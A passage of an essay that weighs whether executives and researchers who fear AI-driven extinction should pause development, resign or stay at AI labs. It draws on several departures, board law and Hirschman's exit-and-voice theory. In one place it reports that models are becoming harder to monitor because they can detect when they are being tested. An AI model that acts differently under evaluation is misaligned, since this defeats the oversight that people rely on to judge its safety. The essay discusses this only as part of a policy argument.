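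An executive who waits for evidence to change his mind before pausing may wait too long, because one of the failures that would persuade him might cause the catastrophe. Suppose he starts with a 10 percent credence that present methods can't make AI safe. Each new generation of models has a 90 percent chance of a serious failure if the methods can't work, and a 50 percent chance if they can. He would need to see four generations in a row fail before he thought the methods probably can't work, and eight before he was 90 percent sure.

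A 25 percent risk is more than high enough to justify a conditional pause, though it doesn't trigger the promise or prove that Anthropic should stop alone. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Amodei might see about an 80 percent chance of success if Anthropic moves fast and 60 percent if somebody else does, in which case stopping alone would lower the chance of success. With a conditional pause, the choice is between 80 percent if everyone races and something better if everyone takes longer, and Amodei already believes that extra time could greatly reduce the risk.

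An executive who gives these odds should therefore say publicly which rivals would have to stop, what evidence would satisfy him that they had, and how long he would then pause. Amodei's three steps partly do this, but he rejects a pause while asking for coordination. If his real objection is that others would not join, he can call a unilateral pause unwise and still offer to pause if rivals do.

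The November delay suggests a better stopping rule than the promise. Anthropic judged that its alignment and security were not yet good enough for the next model and held the model back, without waiting to conclude that safe AI was impossible. If it publishes the standard it has to meet before training begins in January, and the results that would make it wait longer, its evaluators will be able to check whether it keeps to the rule.

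## Do these odds require leaving the industry?

If a company won't pause and no law forces it to, people who fear the technology can still leave. Leaving can mean that an employee resigns, that a chief executive resigns and leaves the company to a successor, or that a company winds down its frontier work for good. People who tell Amodei to quit if he believes his own numbers often don't say whether they want him to resign or want Anthropic to stop its frontier work.

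### What each kind of exit changes

When an employee resigns, the company loses some labor, which it can usually replace, and the public may gain a witness.

A chief executive's resignation may change the least. The board appoints a successor, who inherits the same models, investors and contracts. Someone who thinks the company should close is unlikely to want the job or get it. Suppose a company lowers the chance of extinction from 26 to 25 percent, and half of that reduction comes from its chief executive's caution. If he resigns and his successor is only ordinarily cautious, the risk rises by half a percentage point, or about 42 million expected deaths. If the company was instead adding to the risk, a successor who runs it the same way adds just as much.

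His resignation might still do good by drawing attention, since more people would listen to the head of Anthropic than to one of its researchers. He could also threaten to resign unless the board agreed to slow down, but he would lose that leverage once he resigned.

A threat to leave is stronger when many people make it at once. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. They wanted to keep their chief executive, not to slow anything down. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing made no such threat, although the letter had nearly as many signatories as OpenAI and several smaller laboratories had employees, combined, in 2023.

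Only winding down the company directly changes what gets built. This ends the company's contribution to the danger, except for whatever work rivals take over, but it also ends any good the company was doing.

### Who can wind down a company?

A chief executive can't take his company out of the industry alone, because he answers to a board and the board answers to shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the purpose in the charter. PitchBook (2026) includes this duty in its assessment of Anthropic for investors.

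The duty leaves directors a good deal of freedom. A court will normally accept their decision if they were informed, had no personal stake in it, and chose something a person of sound judgment could approve. Directors with serious evidence that the next model might kill everyone could stop training it and defend the decision in court, partly because stopping would also protect the shareholders' lives.

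But the law doesn't require them to stop. *Longitudinal review*, a page on Anthropic Lies, an anonymous site hostile to the company, fairly points out that the law gives boards discretion rather than imposing a hard constraint from outside. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over how the directors strike the balance, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares. Once the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough if that is less.

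Investors could also resist by changing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Its members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and according to the blog Parallax, directors they chose have made up a majority of the board since April 2026. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this power as a failsafe that protects shareholders from the trustees, and says the required majority grows over time. Fortune (2026) calls it a "kill switch" in an article about a legal paper, though the paper itself prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's.

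The resistance to a wind-down would depend on its form. Dissolving a Delaware company, or selling nearly everything it owns, ordinarily requires a shareholder vote. The board can decide on its own to stop training stronger models while the company keeps selling its existing ones. Investors might then try to replace the directors, and staff might leave for rivals, as OpenAI's staff nearly did in 2023. So the law doesn't forbid a chief executive from attempting a wind-down, though he might not succeed.

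He also creates some of these constraints himself. Each round of investment adds people who expect a return, and a share listing adds many more. An executive who thinks there is a 25 percent chance of things going really badly can foresee that he may one day want to stop. He should therefore tell investors this before they buy, and protect the board's power to halt training while he still has the bargaining strength to do it. A founder with voting control, as Musk has long had at SpaceX, is less able to hold others responsible for the company's decisions.

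### Similar fears, different choices

Employees have no such power over the company, but they can decide more freely whether to leave it. Five people who take the risk of extinction seriously have made different choices.

| Person | Work | Stated odds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Training new models | No figure | Left the industry |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment research | Above 10% within ten years | Stayed at Anthropic |
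| Samuel Marks | Safety research | No figure | Stayed at Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural network research | 10–20% | Left Google |
| Joe Carlsmith | Designing Claude's character | Double digits | Joined Anthropic |

Coxon, who worked on pretraining, announced his resignation in seven posts on 8 September 2026. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he wrote in one post that the final push to superintelligence should not start "from a private company's Slack", and in another that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The suggested ban partly answers the complaint that he proposed nothing.

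He told Axios' *Scoop* that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to "cut corners". He said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing ahead. Models were also becoming harder to monitor, partly because they can now detect when someone is testing them. He quit because of the combination of harder monitoring and pressure to win.

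*Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarizes a WIRED interview in which Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He suggested that the two companies start by agreeing to limits on AI that improves itself. So he accepts the comparative safety defence's factual claim that Anthropic is more careful, but denies that this justifies joining the race.

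Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested. That makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company's shares, and Forlini, otherwise a critic, gives him credit for leaving when he did. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, a rival that might benefit if his warning hurt Anthropic. But he was harsher about OpenAI than about Anthropic, and he would lose money if the warning frightened investors away from AI altogether.

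Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and stayed. The only reason he gives in his post is that he believes Anthropic is "trying its best". This is a reason to prefer Anthropic to a company that isn't trying, but a company can try its best and still make a catastrophe more likely. His job may be a better reason to stay, since he leads research on the problem that he says Anthropic has no plan to solve. If he resigned, one fewer person would be working on it.

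Marks gives that reason himself, writing that he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will reduce the chance of extinction. He acknowledges that researchers can so far nudge models towards better behavior but can't robustly align them, and that "insofar as there is a plan", it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors. He also says many employees of AI companies desperately want to slow down.

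Hinton left Google in May 2023 for a different reason. Lichtenberg recounts that Hinton had come to think general AI was closer than he once believed, and wanted to talk about the danger without considering the effect on his employer. He said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly. He was 75, and Google could do without his work, but his reputation made his freedom to speak very valuable. He told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself for his life's work with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it.

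Carlsmith, by contrast, joined Anthropic in 2025. In the essay explaining why, he writes that the medical and economic benefits of AI don't currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He thinks that in a wiser world, nobody would let Anthropic do what it is doing. He joined because somebody will decide what values and character Claude should have, and he thought he could help, as a philosopher who had studied the dangers for years.

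He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, but his choice doesn't depend on that, because a person can do good inside an organization that does harm overall. He concedes, though, that an employee will by default strengthen whatever the organization is already doing, so anyone who claims to be an exception has to show how.

The five people's odds hardly predict what they did. Their jobs predict it better, since the one who was making models more capable at the time left the industry, while the safety researchers stayed. There are exceptions, such as Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since its formation when he resigned in February 2026, warning of a world "in peril", according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

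### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman studied what people do when an organization they belong to goes wrong in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). They can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and try to change it, which he calls voice. Complaints carry more weight when they come from someone who might leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality leave first, and the organization loses its best critics.

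If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, a rule requiring everyone who fears extinction to resign would remove many of an AI company's most senior people and leave the work to those who fear extinction least, which is a serious danger. The rule would also favor careless companies unless it applied at every company, and people who dismiss the risk have no reason to follow it.

Hirschman also saw that exit doesn't free anyone from a public evil. A passenger who gives up on a bad railway no longer suffers from its delays, but Coxon will share whatever future Anthropic helps to bring about. Hirschman argued that when the government of a great power can do enormous harm, it may be useful for some of its wiser officials to stay longer than self-respect would suggest, provided they speak up at the decisive moment. But he suspected that governments suffer from too much of this patience.

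One of his examples is the American officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Their superiors gave them a recognized role as the doubters, which let them feel they had done their duty by objecting and let everyone else discount their objections in advance as predictable. An AI company could treat its worried researchers the same way. Anthropic deserves credit for employing people who can publicly agree with a departing critic, but their freedom to object doesn't show that their objections change anything.

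Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) asks whether Coxon would have done more good by raising his concerns from inside. Most people in his position probably wouldn't. He was a newcomer who didn't decide how fast Anthropic went, and leaving gave him more of a voice than he could have had by staying. Hubinger runs a team and his colleagues rely on his judgment, so he would give up more influence by leaving than Coxon did.

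### Degrees of complicity

A person can also have reason to leave because of what she is helping others to do, even if her departure won't stop them. Williams's George objects to making weapons for this reason. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for humanitarian organizations, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). How much blame a contributor deserves depends on how bad the main wrong is, how voluntarily and knowingly she contributes to it, how much her contribution matters, and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose.

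Lepora and Goodin apply this to the camps in Zaire that sheltered Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide. The killers controlled many of the camps and used the aid to feed and rebuild their forces. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew that year, while other sections stayed for a time because refugees would die without doctors. Lepora and Goodin think that aid workers who stayed could be complicit and yet, in some circumstances, right to stay, because complicity counts against an act but isn't always decisive.

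Whether an AI company's employees are complicit depends largely on whether the company is doing something wrong. If Anthropic lowers the risk of extinction and imposes the remaining risk on acceptable terms, its staff have nothing to be complicit in. If it doesn't, a pretraining researcher contributes more to the wrong than an accountant does, because her work makes the next model more powerful. Someone who believes the odds of extinction exceed 10 percent also contributes more knowingly than a colleague who has honestly concluded that they are tiny. But nobody should escape blame by deliberately avoiding thinking about the odds.

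Safety researchers have the best case for staying, because they generally aim to prevent a catastrophe and their work may do so. But safety work is hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published a method for training AI systems on human judgments of their behavior, partly to make AI do what people want. OpenAI later used a version of that method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success set off much of the present race. A model that follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. Safety staff can also improve a company's reputation, which helps it recruit people for its other work.

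One way for a researcher to judge her work is to ask whether the world would be safer if every rival had the result tomorrow. It would be safer if they all learned how to detect that a model was hiding its aims, but probably more dangerous if they learned how to train a model in half the time, at least until researchers know how to control what they are training. If her work fails this test, she doesn't have to leave the industry to stop doing it. She can first ask to move to safety work.

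### Is the duty stronger for those who set the pace?

The people who set an AI company's pace contribute far more to the danger than the people who study that danger. They decide how large the next model will be, when to start training it and whether to use it to build its successor. On Lepora and Goodin's account, if the work is wrong, they are committing the wrong themselves, not merely assisting in it.

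This doesn't mean executives should be the first to leave, because they can also slow the company down. A captain who thinks his ship is going too fast through fog should slow it down rather than resign and let someone who likes the speed take over. Amodei showed in November that he could delay a training run. As long as he has that power, his stated odds give him a duty to use it well, which is more demanding than a duty to leave. He would have a strong reason to leave if the board or the investors took that power away and kept him on to reassure the public.

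The case for resigning is therefore clearest for mid-level researchers, who add to the danger by making models more capable but can't limit it because they have no say over the pace. Coxon was one of them. Someone in his position who agrees with him about the risk would need a particular reason to stay, such as a realistic prospect of moving to safety work or a plan to press for change with enough colleagues that the company can't ignore them.

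### What have departures achieved?

Coxon's resignation drew wide attention. Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo, while Sharma's had drawn about a million. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence.

The size of the audience is poor evidence that the warning was better than earlier ones. Lichtenberg points out that Americans had meanwhile turned against data centers, and that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible whether or not it is true. The main cause, according to paddo, was that current employees of Anthropic and OpenAI backed Coxon up. If so, exit and voice worked together, since those who stayed did much to make the resignation effective.

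It is harder to find conduct that Coxon changed. Amodei published his September essay on pacing four days after the posts and then told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But the essay gives other reasons for slowing down, including the attack on Hugging Face. According to Nolan, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had publicly backed slowing down two days before Coxon resigned. Hundreds of researchers had signed the letter on pacing in July, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting his bill to pause AI development. The resignation may have led some of these people to act sooner or made it safer for them to speak, but the order of events can't show that it did.

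Paddo's own verdict was that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was reasonable when Paddo wrote it in September. In November Anthropic did give something up by delaying its next model, but Amodei has not credited Coxon with the decision in anything he has published.

Earlier departures had mixed results. After Hinton left Google, the company kept developing AI and released its first Gemini models the same year. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike went to Anthropic and Sutskever founded another AI company, so their exit removed little talent from the industry.

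One departure from the same period did change a company's practice. OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused and left. Within days of Vox reporting the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them, and it released former employees from the promise. The publicity clearly caused this change, which concerned what staff could say rather than how fast OpenAI built its models. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, whose proposals for slowing AI development are among the most detailed available.

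Amodei's own departure from OpenAI may have had the largest effect of any. In *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman liken it to Coxon's. But Amodei stayed in the race to develop AI after he left.

### When does staying stop being defensible?

Almost any job at an AI company can look worth keeping if the stakes are high enough. Suppose a researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading her company to do something that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. In expectation, that would save 83,000 lives, more than most doctors save in a career. But she could make the same argument every year, whatever the company did, and a public resignation might have an equally small chance of doing as much good. If the calculation always favors staying, which she would prefer anyway for reasons such as salary and friends, it can't help her decide whether she should.

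She needs evidence of influence, such as a decision that went differently because of her or research of hers that made a model safer. Having managers who listen is not enough, since Hirschman's doubters had that too. A new employee deserves some time to produce this evidence, but someone who has found none after several years should assume the company would be much the same without her.

Freedom to speak matters most to people who stay in order to warn others. Marks and Hubinger have shown that they have some. Carlsmith arranged his in advance, and needs the company's approval only for public writing about his work there. He says that losing the ability to write as he wishes would be a strong reason to leave. A researcher who invents a way to detect dangerous models could do a lot of good under stricter rules on speech, as long as the company lets her publish it. But if she can neither publish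 nor warn anybody, she has to trust the company to use her work well, and the stated odds are a reason to doubt that it will.

Staying is also hard to defend if nothing would make a person leave. She should write down specific conditions for leaving in advance, while she can still think about them calmly. She might decide to resign if the company trained a model over its own safety team's objections, or campaigned against a law she thought essential. Carlsmith plans to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably, which is sensible for anyone whose equity could be worth a fortune. He has still accepted equity for now, and acknowledges that it could distort his judgment.

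A strict condition can give people a reason to deny that it has been met. Parallax reports that Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to stop partly because it pressured teams to play down what their models could do, according to Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the change. An employee who has promised herself to resign at a certain point may likewise find reasons to think it hasn't come. She can guard against this by telling a friend outside the industry her condition and asking the friend to judge when the company has met it.

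An executive should hold himself to a stricter standard, because thousands of people take his staying as a sign that the work is still justified. He should tell the board which decisions would make him resign, and if it makes one of them, he should resign and publicly explain why. If he left without giving the real reason, the company would replace him and his departure would warn nobody about the danger.
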